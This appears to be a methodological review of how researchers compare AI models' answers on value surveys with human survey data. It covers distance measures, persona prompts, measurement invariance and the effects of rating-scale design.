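| What would people in a country say? | A survey of that country | The model can predict the survey |

A question about what people in a country value has a correct answer, and a model can give it without sharing those values. Researchers who use persona prompts are usually asking this kind of question.

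Studies can easily ask people and models different questions, as ValueCompass did if it used its sample prompt. Libovický replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life" so that models would refuse less often. As a result, people had said how important family was in their own lives, while the models rated its importance in human life generally. Someone without close relatives could answer the two questions quite differently.

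### Distances between two sets of answers

The simplest measure compares averages. Scale all answers to run from 0 to 1, and write *m*(*q*) for the model's average on question *q* and *h*(*q*) for people's. The mean squared difference over *n* questions is

MSD = sum over all *q* of (*m*(*q*) − *h*(*q*))² / *n*

In the example, both averages are 0.5 after scaling, so the MSD is 0.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares whole distributions. With *m*(*i*) as the share of the model's answers that fall on option *i*, and *h*(*i*) as the share of people's,

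KL = sum over all *i* of *m*(*i*) × ln(*m*(*i*) / *h*(*i*))

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical. In the example, the model always chooses an option that no respondent chose, so *h*(3) is 0 and the divergence is infinite. Researchers can avoid this by mixing a small, even share of all five options into both distributions. The divergence is then 6.1 with a share of 1% and 8.5 with 0.1%, so results from studies that treat empty options differently are not comparable.

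The result also depends on the direction of the formula. If the model always answered 1, its divergence would be only ln 2 = 0.69, although it would miss half the population. Swapping *m* and *h* would make the divergence infinite. As written, the formula penalizes a model much more for giving answers that people never give than for leaving out answers that people do give.

It also ignores the order of the options, so a model that answers 2 where people answer 1 is as far off as one that answers 5. The Wasserstein distance accounts for order by measuring the average number of points the answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here that is 2 points, or 0.5 when divided by the length of the scale.

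These measures all compare answers one question at a time, so a model can match people perfectly on every question while combining the answers in a way that no person does. Suppose 50 people rate tradition 5 and novelty 1, and another 50 rate tradition 1 and novelty 5. A model rates both 5 in half of its sessions and both 1 in the other half. People and model are split evenly between 1 and 5 on each question, so every distance above is 0, but the two ratings correlate at −1 in people and +1 in the model. A model whose response bias varied between sessions could produce this result.

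Libovický's self-correlation distance is designed to detect this. He calculates the correlation between every pair of questions, once across people and once across the model's sessions, which gives two square tables. The distance between them is

distance = √(sum over all entries of (*r*(model) − *r*(human))²)

In the example, the table lists the pair twice, and each entry differs by 2, so the distance is √(4 + 4) = 2.83. This measure makes sense only if each session can be treated as a respondent. The distance also tests that assumption, since sessions that behaved like people would show correlations similar to those of people.

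### Close averages with the wrong structure

Libovický gave 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM (built for European languages) and Qwen 2.5. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are out of date for leading models. He asked the questions in English, German and Czech, and kept the whole questionnaire in one conversation so that he could relate the answers within a session to each other.

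Libovický used two versions of the prompt, one for a number alone and one for a step-by-step justification followed by a number (chain-of-thought prompting). He tried greedy decoding and sampling with both. His human data came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China, with between 1,200 and 3,036 people per country.

The table gives the results for English prompts and American respondents. Greedy decoding produces only one set of answers, so it has no self-correlation distance.

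| Model | Prompt | MSD, greedy | MSD, sampling | KL, greedy | KL, sampling | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3 | Step by step | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Mistral | Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 | 1.17 |
| Mistral | Step by step | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| EuroLLM | Number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.91 | 0.72 | 1.56 |
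| EuroLLM | Step by step | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.27 | 2.13 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Step by step | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.60 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

Between human populations, the MSD ranges from 0.009 (Americans and Britons) to 0.069 (Germans and Iranians), the divergence from 0.07 to 0.44, and the self-correlation distance from 0.64 to 0.95.

With step-by-step prompts and sampling, Mistral came closest to Americans on averages. Its MSD of 0.022 means a typical gap of √0.022 = 0.15, or 15% of the scale, slightly less than the gap between Czechs and Germans. Its divergence of 0.26 was also the lowest in the table. But its self-correlation distance was 1.62, far above the distance between any two human populations.

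A self-correlation distance can be large because the correlations are too strong or because the wrong questions are correlated. Libovický also reports the norm of each correlation table, which is its distance from a table of zeros and indicates the overall strength of the correlations. The norm is 2.80 for Mistral and 1.66 for Americans. Two tables with these norms must be at least 2.80 − 1.66 = 1.14 apart, so excessive strength alone puts Mistral outside the human range. Llama 3 with step-by-step prompts has a norm of 1.70, almost the same as Americans, but its distance is 1.29, so its answers are correlated about as strongly as people's are but in a different pattern.

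This reasoning assumes that Libovický scaled norms and distances the same way. He must have scaled them, because an unscaled table for 143 questions would have a norm of nearly 12 from the 1s on its diagonal alone. His figures can therefore be compared with each other but not with those of other studies.

Libovický found that all four models were too consistent on questions about cultural identity and national pride. Asking the questions in a single conversation may be partly responsible, since earlier answers can influence later ones. Sampling error may also contribute. A correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.1 with 100 sessions but only 0.02 with 2,596 Americans, so a model's correlations are noisier unless the researcher runs thousands of sessions.

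Across all models, languages and countries, the self-correlation distance was negatively correlated with the MSD (−.39), so the setups whose average answers were closest to people's tended to differ more from them in correlation structure. Libovický states that the distances between models and people are consistently larger than those between populations, but his detailed results include exceptions. For example, the distance between Llama 3's number-only answers in English and the Chinese data is only 0.93. Correlations were weak in both datasets, which limits how large the distance between them can be.

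Greedy decoding gave a higher MSD in every row. It returns one whole number per question, whereas an average over many sessions can fall between whole numbers, as a population average does. The table also shows higher divergence under greedy decoding in seven of the eight rows. The paper's text states the opposite, but the table is more plausible. If a model always picks option *c*, the formula reduces to ln(1 / *h*(*c*)), so Llama 3's divergence of 1.71 means it typically picked an answer given by only about 18% of Americans.

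Libovický recommends step-by-step prompts and at least 100 sampled sessions. Sampling is well justified if the sessions are to represent a population. The case for step-by-step prompts is weaker, because they reduced the sampled MSD for three of the models but doubled it for EuroLLM.

### Models as single respondents

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, treat each model as one respondent and compare it with individual people. They used 47 questions from the latest European Social Survey, including the 21-item PVQ, with answers from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each question 20 times and kept each model's most frequent answer.

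Majority voting hides how consistent a model is. In an average run, about five of DeepSeek V4's answers differed from its majority answers, compared with one of Claude Opus 4.7's. Wightman and colleagues repeated their analysis with this variation included, and the results suggest that it makes little difference.

For a question with *R* options, a person's answer *p* and a model's answer *a*, their alignment score is

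1 − |*p* − *a*| / *R*

Each model's overall score is an average over the questions that all the models answered, and these scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. If people's answers were spread evenly over six options, a respondent who always picked 3 would be 1.5 points away from people on average and score 1 − 1.5 / 6 = 0.75, while one who always picked 6 would score 0.58. A moderate respondent can score well without sharing anyone's priorities, so the overall scores are weak evidence that a model's priorities match people's.

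The differences between groups are more informative. The models were closer to people with more education and higher incomes and to people from more western countries in Europe. Alignment also varied with occupation and religion. A person's country alone explained about as much of the variation in alignment as all 15 social characteristics together, and the two combined explained considerably more. A study that compares a model only with national averages misses the differences within countries. Some of these differences could arise because certain groups give more moderate answers, which brings them closer to any model that also answers moderately.

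Researchers can also treat a set of models as a population. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires on personality, values, emotions and well-being to 50 models, one item per request. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and applied principal component analysis. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models, and the second for 12.0%. Of the 45 scores, 32 had correlations above .5 or below −.5 with the first component.

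To find out what the component reflects, Plisiecki and colleagues asked three psychology interns to rate 300 items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. Models high on the component tended to agree more with items about inner experience and less with items that make a respondent look good. The six properties accounted for only 22% of the differences between items in how they related to the component.

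In another test, the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, which reduced disagreement among the models on some items. A score based on the models' original answers to those items correlated with the component at .86, which fits the idea that models differ in how readily they claim human experiences as their own.

On a value survey, two models can therefore differ on hedonism because one is more likely to answer that it enjoys things. That difference would not be specific to hedonism and would appear on many other questionnaires. The 47.1% has no human benchmark because no group of people took the same 45 questionnaires.

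### Persona prompts as stand-ins for groups

Many studies try to obtain a population by assigning personas to a model. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared this with fine-tuning, or further training on selected text. It used Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024, and ten groups: men, women, people over 30, older people, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, Middle Easterners, liberals and conservatives. The study either prompted the model to answer as a member of a group or used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model fine-tuned on posts from Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions.

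One study comparing OpinionGPT with persona prompting drew 500 answers per group to each of 193 World Values Survey questions. It measured their distance from the group's real answers, using the Wasserstein distance wherever the options had an order. OpinionGPT came closer for eight of the ten groups. The persona-prompted model's answers varied less than people's even without a persona, and adding one reduced the variation further. Sometimes all 500 answers were the same. OpinionGPT often overstated disagreement within a group.

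The ranking changed when Williams and colleagues looked at relations between questions. They averaged each group's answers to each question, then correlated these averages across the ten groups for every pair of questions. They did this for the real and the simulated answers and compared the two sets of correlations. Persona prompting matched the human pattern at .16 and OpinionGPT at .09, while two random halves of the human data matched at .999. When the questions were combined into 12 topics, persona prompting reached .24 and OpinionGPT fell to about zero. OpinionGPT came closer than persona prompting to the size of the individual human correlations between questions, but not between topics.

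These correlations describe groups, not individuals. If religious countries also trust their governments more, religion and trust will correlate across countries even if religious people within each country trust the government less. With only ten groups, one or two unusual ones can also determine a correlation. The study shows that single-question results can improve without the structure improving, but one small model is weak evidence for choosing between the two methods.

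### A coding mismatch that widened the gap

A more direct test is to give a model the profiles of real people and compare its answers with theirs. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, did this with 263 employees in Lithuania, who had answered 68 items on their attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. For each of 100 employees, 37 models received eleven facts, such as gender, age, education and position, and filled in the questionnaire as that person.

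Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined five comparisons, including item distributions, item correlations and group differences, into a similarity score from 0 to 1. Their benchmark was a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial answers with the same distributions and correlations as real ones, without a language model. In the first version of their paper, published in August, the best model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.714, slightly above the copula's 0.688.

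*Probable but Not Valid*, the October follow-up by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), reports that both scores were wrong. Thirteen of the 68 items are reverse-keyed. The file of human answers had the scores for these items reversed, so that a high number always meant a favourable attitude, but the file of model answers had the original numbers.

The item "I usually resist new ideas" shows the effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, people averaged 1.86 and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.97, so the real gap was 0.11 points. The analysis instead compared the model's 1.97 with people's reversed score, 6 − 1.86 = 4.14, and found a gap of 2.17 points.

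The mismatch also reversed the sign of these items' correlations with the other 55. Correcting it raised the scores of all 36 models that remained in the ranking, by a median of 0.093, and changed their order. GPT-5.4-mini rose to 0.743 but dropped from first place to tenth, and MiniMax M3 moved into first with 0.813.

The copula's score was too low because the program had failed to find one of the score's five components and had counted it as zero. The corrected score is 0.927 when the researchers fit the copula to all 263 employees, and 0.824 when they fit it only to the 163 employees whom the models did not imitate. The corrections brought the models closer to people but removed their lead over the copula, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė still conclude that model answers cannot replace a human sample.

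Different users number the PVQ's answer boxes in opposite directions, so the same mistake could affect every item. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend checking at least one item with a known answer in both files. With the PVQ, a researcher could check that people in the human file rate benevolence above power.

### How well a persona represents a person or a group

The follow-up tested 47 models that write text, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5, and 14 "decision models", a new type that returns a probability for every point on a rating scale. Newer models did no better than older ones. In five of ten product lines, the latest release scored lower than an earlier one by more than resampling noise.

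The text-generating models again gave answers that were too coherent. The average correlation between two items was .36 for the median model, compared with .22 among the 263 employees. Libovický found excessive correlations in several much smaller models without personas, so neither the age of his models nor his prompts can fully explain them.

Decision models have the opposite weakness. If a researcher draws each answer at random from the model's probabilities, the item distributions come close to the human ones, but much of the correlation pattern disappears because the draws are independent. As a benchmark without any model, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė drew every item independently from the real employees' answers. The result scored 0.99 out of 1 for its distributions and 0 for its correlations.

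Personas reproduced some average differences between groups. When the researchers changed only a persona's position between managerial and non-managerial, the median text-writing model's answers moved by 0.47 human standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 between real managers and other employees. Changing the persona's gender had little effect on the models' answers, and the employees' answers showed no reliable difference between women and men.

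Predicting individuals was much harder. The researchers compared each forecast with a simple rule that predicts each employee's answers from the answer frequencies of the other 163. A statistical model that used the same profile facts improved on this rule by only 1.0%. All 14 decision models did worse than the rule, by 6% to 55%.

The researchers gave 31 text-writing models the questionnaire 20 times per profile, with up to 30 profiles, and used the spread of the repeated answers as the forecast. These forecasts were 41% to 104% worse than the rule. Entropy measures spread and is 0 when all answers are the same. The models' answers varied far too little, with a median entropy of 0.32, compared with 1.36 for the employees.

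A profile predicts so little about how someone answers that people with the same profile must differ almost as much as employees in general. If each run of a persona represented a different person with that profile, the runs would vary about as widely. They vary far less, so running one persona 20 times is more like asking one imaginary person 20 times than like surveying 20 people.

### Measurement invariance between people and models

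Even a close match between averages is hard to interpret unless the survey items work the same way for the model as for people. They do not always work the same way across human populations. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods, who warn that value scales from the World Values Survey lack configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. The PVQ does better, but the tests on the European Social Survey did not establish scalar invariance for it.

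This affects the human benchmarks too. Libovický compares a model's distance from Americans with the distance between Germans and Iranians, but the distance between Germans and Iranians may include differences in how people understood the questions. Falling within the range of human populations is therefore a rather loose standard for a model.

Testing invariance in a model requires variation, because a researcher can estimate how strongly an item responds to a trait only if the trait differs between respondents. Greedy decoding with one prompt provides none. The researcher has to create the variation, and each way of doing so tests something different:

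- Repeated sessions vary by chance and through the influence of earlier answers.
- Personas vary in the people they describe, so they test the model's picture of those people.
- Different models vary in response bias and in how readily they claim human experience.

None of these shows whether a model's default rating of 5 for security means the same as a person's 5. A model could pass the test perfectly when it plays a hundred characters and still use the scale differently when it answers without a character. Centring would not correct this difference if its size varied between items.

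Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried an invariance test in the August audit but left it out of their scores because the statistical models did not reliably reach a solution with this sample size. They did not try again in the October audit, when 13 of the 68 items had no variation in the rounded answers of two decision models.

They instead used a less demanding check, Tucker's coefficient of congruence, which measures how similarly the items group together in two samples. A value of 1 means the groupings are identical, and researchers usually require at least .85 for a fair similarity. In the October results, 100 of the real employees scored .97 against the full sample, the median text-writing model scored .82, and the decision models scored .39 to .79. The best-scoring model, MiniMax M3, reached .87. Most models would therefore probably fail even configural invariance, which must hold before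 averages can be compared. These figures apply to work questionnaires in Lithuanian, and nobody has yet published equivalent figures for a leading model's default answers to the PVQ.

### What small online samples can support

The human sample also has limits. The Lithuanian employees answered an anonymous online questionnaire in March and April 2020, during the country's first pandemic lockdown. They were volunteers, not a random sample, and 76% were women. If a model's answers differ from theirs, running the model more times will not establish whether it differs from Lithuanian employees in general or only from those who answered this questionnaire that spring.

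Small subgroups are also a problem, as with the four people per context in ValueCompass. In the Lithuanian data, graduates and people with secondary education appear to differ by 0.44 standard deviations, but only 15 people had secondary education, and the 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 1.04. A model showing a difference of 0.3 and one showing 0.9 would both be compatible with that result.

A second sample of people is a useful standard for judging a model. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė repeatedly drew 100 of the remaining employees and scored them against the original 100, as they did with the models. The real people averaged 0.79 on the combined score, and eight models scored higher, the best at 0.84. On item distributions alone, the second group of people scored 0.99 and no language model exceeded 0.90. The models offset this with higher scores on components where even two groups of real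 people agreed poorly. With 100 respondents, researchers can use the combined score to identify poor imitations, but not to determine whether the best models resemble the population as well as another sample of people would.

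## How the rating scale changes the measured agreement

If two studies use different rating scales, collecting more answers doesn't make them comparable. The PVQ has six labelled response options, the Schwartz Value Survey runs from −1 to 7, and ValueCompass uses −2 to 2. Researchers often convert such ratings to a common 0-to-1 range before comparing them, but this is valid only if a respondent would get the same converted score on any of the scales.

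### An experiment with sixteen scales

*Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, October 2026) tested this assumption on five models, including GPT 5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The models scored human-written texts for political leaning (1,700 news sentences), sentiment (5,000 film reviews) and toxicity (5,000 online comments). They did not state any values.

The researchers built sixteen scales by combining two formats (any number in the range, or whole numbers only), four lengths (3, 5, 11 or 21 points) and two kinds of numbering (signed, such as −2 to 2, or unsigned, such as 1 to 5). They converted all scores to 0–1 and compared pairs of scales that differed in only one of these respects. For each pair, they calculated how far a text's score moved on average and how many texts moved between the low, middle and high thirds of the range.

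| What changed | Average movement of a score | Texts that changed category |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.098 | 19.2% |
| Number of points | 0.098 | 18.2% |
| Signed or unsigned numbers | 0.085 | 20.3% |

A movement of 0.1 is as large as the distances that Shen and colleagues interpret in ValueCompass. Detailed scoring criteria in the prompt made almost no difference. Having three of the models reason more before answering reduced the average movement by only 0.006 to 0.016.

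Sampling and rounding explain part of the movement. The models sampled their answers, so two runs on the same scale would also have differed somewhat. If scores were spread evenly over the range, rounding them to a three-point scale would move them by 0.125 on average, compared with the observed movement of 0.146 between the two formats at that length. On a 21-point scale, however, rounding would account for only about 0.013 of the observed 0.078.

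The effect also depended on the subject. Between 29% and 40% of the comments rated for toxicity changed category, but only 8–10% of the film reviews rated for sentiment did. We therefore can't predict from an experiment on texts how far a model's value ratings would move. The results are still a reason to check, because a model that rates its own values also has to turn a judgement into a number.

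### Number of points

*Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales* (Sun, Schmidt and Henry, 2025) simulated human respondents whose true scores were known. When the amount of error in an answer didn't depend on the length of the scale, accuracy improved up to about 5–10 options and then levelled off. When the error grew with the number of options, accuracy peaked at seven, five or four options, depending on how fast the error grew. It is plausible that error grows with the number of options, because few people can tell 71 from 72 on a 100-point scale, but the simulation doesn't show how fast it grows in practice.

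The human studies that Sun and colleagues review reach different conclusions about how many points a rating scale should have. One found seven points best and a decline beyond ten, another recommended 18 to 24, and a third found a six-point scale less reliable than a four-point one. The PVQ's six options are a reasonable choice, but this evidence does not show that six is right for every questionnaire.

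No single scale length was best for models either. In the experiment by Jo and colleagues, models' ratings of sentiment agreed least with human judgements on three-point scales of whole numbers. For political leaning, agreement with the labels was higher on short scales, with F1 falling from 0.58 on three points to 0.48 on 21. These labels describe the news outlet rather than the sentence, so they are a rough standard.

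### Signed and unsigned numbers

Negative numbers change what people think the bottom of the scale means. Jo and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment by the survey researcher Norbert Schwarz and others, who kept the labels at the ends of a scale the same but numbered it either 0 to 10 or −5 to 5. People chose the lower half less often on the −5 to 5 version. They took its low end to mean the opposite of the quality in question, not just its absence. A 2007 experiment also found that numbering a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 instead of 1 to 7 moved answers towards the positive end.

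Using signed numbers strongly affected how models rated toxicity. On scales that allowed decimals, models placed 47–52% of comments in the top third of the scale with signed numbers and only 12–22% with unsigned ones. They seem to have used 0 to mean "not toxic" on both. When scores are converted to a range of 0 to 1, a mildly toxic comment with a score of 2 becomes 0.2 if the original scale ran from 0 to 10, but 0.7 if it ran from −5 to 5.

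A value's importance, like toxicity, runs from none to a great deal, so unsigned numbers suit it better. Agreement has an opposite, disagreement, so the signed scale in ValueCompass is defensible. But a respondent who reads the scale's 0 as "not important" will give higher ratings than one who reads it as "neutral".

Using different scales for models and people can create a gap between them even when they give the same answer. If ValueCompass gave the model the four options in its sample prompt, "agree" converts to 0.67 for the model and 0.75 for people, who had five options, so a model and a person who both answered "agree" would be 0.08 apart.

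### Labels, midpoints and "irrelevant"

Vera Pichardo's *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) cites earlier survey research in which people answered more consistently when scale points described behaviour than when they had abstract labels. Jo and colleagues did not test labels separately for models. All their scales defined the bottom, middle and top, but the whole-number scales also named the intermediate points, for example "slightly toxic", so their comparison of formats may include an effect of labels.

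*Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) made two changes to the PVQ for models that played invented respondents. It listed the answer options without numbers or letters, because earlier studies had found that this made models less sensitive to the prompt. It also replaced "like me" with "like them", and reports that this gave better results. The second change matters when comparing such answers with human data, because people judged the likeness to themselves.

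A midpoint lets a respondent avoid taking sides, but the same midpoint score can represent several different answers. The prompt for political leaning listed absent, balanced, mixed, ambiguous or unclear evidence as reasons to choose the middle. The models placed 44–67% of the sentences in the middle third, compared with 19% for the human labels. In a value survey, a person who answers "neutral" may likewise be torn, indifferent or unsure. The PVQ has no midpoint, so the same person has to choose between "a little like me" and "not like me". ValueCompass has one, so comparing its scores with PVQ scores means comparing respondents who could stay neutral with respondents who had to pick a side.

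An "irrelevant" or "don't know" option separates some of these cases. Participants in ValueCompass who called a value irrelevant often explained that AI is a robot or is coded, so they were rejecting the question rather than the value. Suppose two of four people answer "agree" (0.75) for wealth and two answer "irrelevant", while a model answers "disagree" (0.25). Leaving out the irrelevant answers gives a human score of 0.75 and a distance of 0.5. Counting them as neutral gives 0.625 and a distance of 0.375. This difference of 0.125 is larger than most of the distances under discussion, so a study should report the share of "irrelevant" answers separately and offer the option to models too.

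### Bunching and the top of the scale

Models often use only a few of the numbers on a rating scale. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, since replaced by newer ones, to score political texts from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Scores based on human comparisons of the same advertisements did not show this pattern.

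Bunching probably comes in part from the training text, where some numbers are much more common than others. In one large collection, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent". Jo and colleagues also found clusters at whole numbers and at the midpoint in newer models.

Averaging a model's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking a single answer can spread the scores out again. This fails when the model puts nearly all its probability on one number, as Llama-3.3-70B did, and its averages stayed in clusters. Llama-3.3-70B still ranked the advertisements about as well as Qwen-2.5-72B, but the distances between its scores were less accurate.

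People's ratings also cluster, especially at the top of the scale. *The signal is the ceiling* (Hong, Potteiger and Zapata, 2026) analyses a survey of some 10,000 baseball fans, about half of whom rated their visit 9 or 10 out of 10. Value questionnaires are prone to the same problem because they list goals that most people find desirable.

A ceiling can erase a priority. Suppose a model's underlying ratings for equality, safety and freedom are 6, 5 and 3, and a bias adds one point to each. Without a ceiling they would become 7, 6 and 4, and centring would restore the original differences. On a scale that ends at 6, they become 6, 6 and 4:

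- original ratings 6, 5, 3: centred scores +1.33, +0.33, −1.67
- ratings with bias and ceiling 6, 6, 4: centred scores +0.67, +0.67, −1.33

Equality no longer ranks above safety. No calculation can recover the difference between them from these three numbers, because underlying ratings of 5, 5 and 3 would have produced the same answers.

Asking the model repeatedly can help if it sometimes chooses 5 for one of the two values. Otherwise the researcher needs a question that separates the top values, such as a direct choice between them. The Schwartz Value Survey reduces the problem by asking respondents to pick their most important value before they rate the others. Researchers lose this safeguard when they give models the survey's items one at a time.

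### Cutting a scale into "agree" and "disagree"

Reducing ratings to two classes makes results easy to explain, but the cutoff can matter more than the size of the disagreement. Shen and colleagues don't state where they divide the converted scale for their alignment rate. If the cutoff is 0.5, then

| People's score | Model's score | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | Conflict |
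| 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.40 | Agreement |

The distance in the second row is twenty times as large as in the first. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the division loses information, so they also report distances.

Small changes to the scale can move many scores across a cutoff. In the experiment by Jo and colleagues, switching between signed and unsigned numbers moved scores less than either of the other two changes did, but it changed the category of more texts.

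Changing the rating scale can change an F1 score substantially. In the invented example above, people reject six values and a model rejects 20, including five of the people's six, which gives an F1 of 0.38. Suppose seven of the 15 values that only the model rejects have scores just below 0.5, and a new scale lifts them just above it. F1 rises to 10 / 19, or 0.53, although the ratings have hardly changed. A study that reports an alignment rate should therefore recalculate it with slightly higher and lower cutoffs.

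### Treating ordered categories as numbers

Averaging even uncut ratings assumes that neighbouring answers are equally far apart. Suppose two nurses rate freedom and the rules on a four-point scale. Both rate freedom 3, while one rates the rules 1 and the other rates them 4. Freedom has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But the nurses may see a much larger step between the third and fourth answers than between the others. If the top answer were scored 7 instead of 4 to reflect this, the rules would average 4 and come first. Any score above 5 for the top answer would reverse the order.

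Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, studied how likely such reversals are in human data. They measure how uneven a scale is from the gaps between neighbouring answers:

*C* = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation of the gaps

*C* is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. Raising the top answer's score from 4 to 7 gives gaps of 1, 1 and 4, and a *C* of 0.5. Raising it to only 5, where the two averages are equal, gives a *C* of 0.25.

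To find realistic values of *C*, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom to place the answers of an eleven-point life-satisfaction scale along a line, according to how far apart they seemed. The average was between 0.15 and 0.20, depending on which respondents the researchers included and which corrections they applied. Three other methods mostly gave somewhat lower values. The reversal in the nurses' example is therefore possible, but it requires a more uneven scale than people use on average.

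The researchers then recalculated 28,522 estimates, from 73 economics papers, of how reported wellbeing varies with factors such as income or unemployment. About 60% of the estimates can change sign if any stretching of the scale is allowed, and about 25% can if only plausible stretching is allowed. Plausible stretching reversed almost none of the papers' main findings that were statistically significant at the 5% level, but the relative size of two effects was much less reliable. Scales for trust, risk and political preferences gave similar results.

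These results support the common practice of averaging ratings to find which of two values people rate higher, provided the difference is clear. They offer less support for a claim that a model is twice as far from Indians as from Germans. The PVQ's answers may also be less evenly spaced than those on a life-satisfaction scale, since four of the six indicate some likeness. Measurements of people also don't show how a model spaces the answers.

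Researchers don't need to know the spacing between answers to check whether it could reverse the order of two values. For each answer above the lowest, they compare how many respondents gave that answer or a higher one for each value. If the same value is ahead every time, no spacing can reverse the order. In the nurses' example, freedom is ahead at 2 or higher and at 3 or higher, but the rules are ahead at 4, so the order depends on the spacing.

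### Rankings and forced choices

Asking respondents to compare values directly avoids many of these problems, at the price of others.

| Method | What the respondent does | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives each value a number | Shows ties and overall level | Open to bunching and ceilings |
| Ranking | Puts all the values in order | Has no top end to run into | Hides distances and ties |
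| Best-worst choice | Picks the most and least important from a short list | Yields many comparisons from two answers | Needs many overlapping lists |
| Forced choice | Picks one of two | Is the simplest task | Needs very many pairs |

Best-worst choice is efficient because picking the best and worst of four values settles five of the six pairwise comparisons, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Ten values form 45 pairs, and the 56 values in ValueCompass form 1,540.

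Like centred ratings, the comparative methods don't show whether a respondent cares about values in general. In a ranking, one value can rise only if another falls, so if the ranks of ten values have equal variance, they correlate at −.11 on average, whatever the respondents believe. A researcher could mistake some of this negative correlation for a conflict between values.

There is good evidence that people's comparisons can work better than their ratings. Licht and colleagues cite research in which trained online workers comparing texts measured qualities such as fear more reliably than experts rating them directly. When models judged texts, comparisons were better than single scores but no better than probability-weighted scores. With five worked examples in the prompt, weighted scores from Qwen-2.5-72B correlated with the human ranking at .87, .92 and .66 on three sets of texts, while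 its comparisons correlated at .84, .87 and .56, though the comparisons reproduced the distances between texts more accurately on two of the three sets. There is no human ranking to check a model's own values against, so researchers can check whether the formats agree but not which one is right.

*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) compared two response formats. GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 work situations and chose among three strategies for managing the feelings they showed to others. In a second run, it rated each strategy from 1 to 5. Every significant link between personality and strategy had the same direction in both formats. For example, more conscientious characters showed their real feelings less. This suggests that broad patterns can hold across response formats, although the study tested invented characters, not the model's default values.

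People's choices are noisy too. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), American participants chose among responses to everyday scenarios and later saw some of the scenarios again with the options reordered. Their answers were consistent 69.4% of the time. A person's choices may therefore differ from a model's no more than they differ from that same person's choices on another occasion.

### Mapping free text to a scale

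The model can also answer in words, with a different program assigning the number. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) used this method to predict whether people would buy a product. The researchers wrote a typical statement for each point on a five-point scale from unlikely to likely to buy. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the reply was to each statement. According to Vera Pichardo, the distributions of the resulting ratings were close to those in 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses.

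Vera Pichardo's own version works in three steps. Suppose a reply has similarities of 0.80, 0.82, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.84 to the statements for points 1 to 5. Such similarities usually lie close together, so the program first stretches them to run from 0 to 1:

stretched similarity = (similarity − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This gives 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 0.5. The program converts these numbers into probabilities using softmax, the formula language models use for token probabilities, with a temperature of 0.2. The fourth point on the scale gets 71% and the third gets 20%. The program then calculates the weighted average, 3.8, and rounds it to 4.

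The main advantage is that the language model never chooses a number, so it can't favour an 8 or the top of the scale. But because of the stretching step, similarities of 0.700, 0.701, 0.703, 0.704 and 0.702 give exactly the same result, even though the reply is almost equally similar to all five statements. A reply that doesn't answer the question can therefore receive a confident rating.

The method was also less accurate than asking a language model to rate the reply. On 69 test replies, it matched the expected rating in 65–67% of cases, or 77% with another embedding model, compared with 87% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 83% for GPT-4o. Accuracy ranged from 33% to 90% between subjects. In a pilot test on 17 replies, the method was 29 percentage points more accurate when the statements used everyday wording instead of formal survey language, a difference of only five replies.

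Vera Pichardo argues for the similarity method because it is independent, whereas a model that rates its own text is marking its own work. He found that the errors of language-model ratings varied only a quarter as much as those of the similarity method. He treats this as a distortion, but less varied errors are usually a good sign. Self-marking also does not explain the narrow spread, because GPT-4o's ratings of Claude's texts showed almost the same spread as Claude's own ratings.

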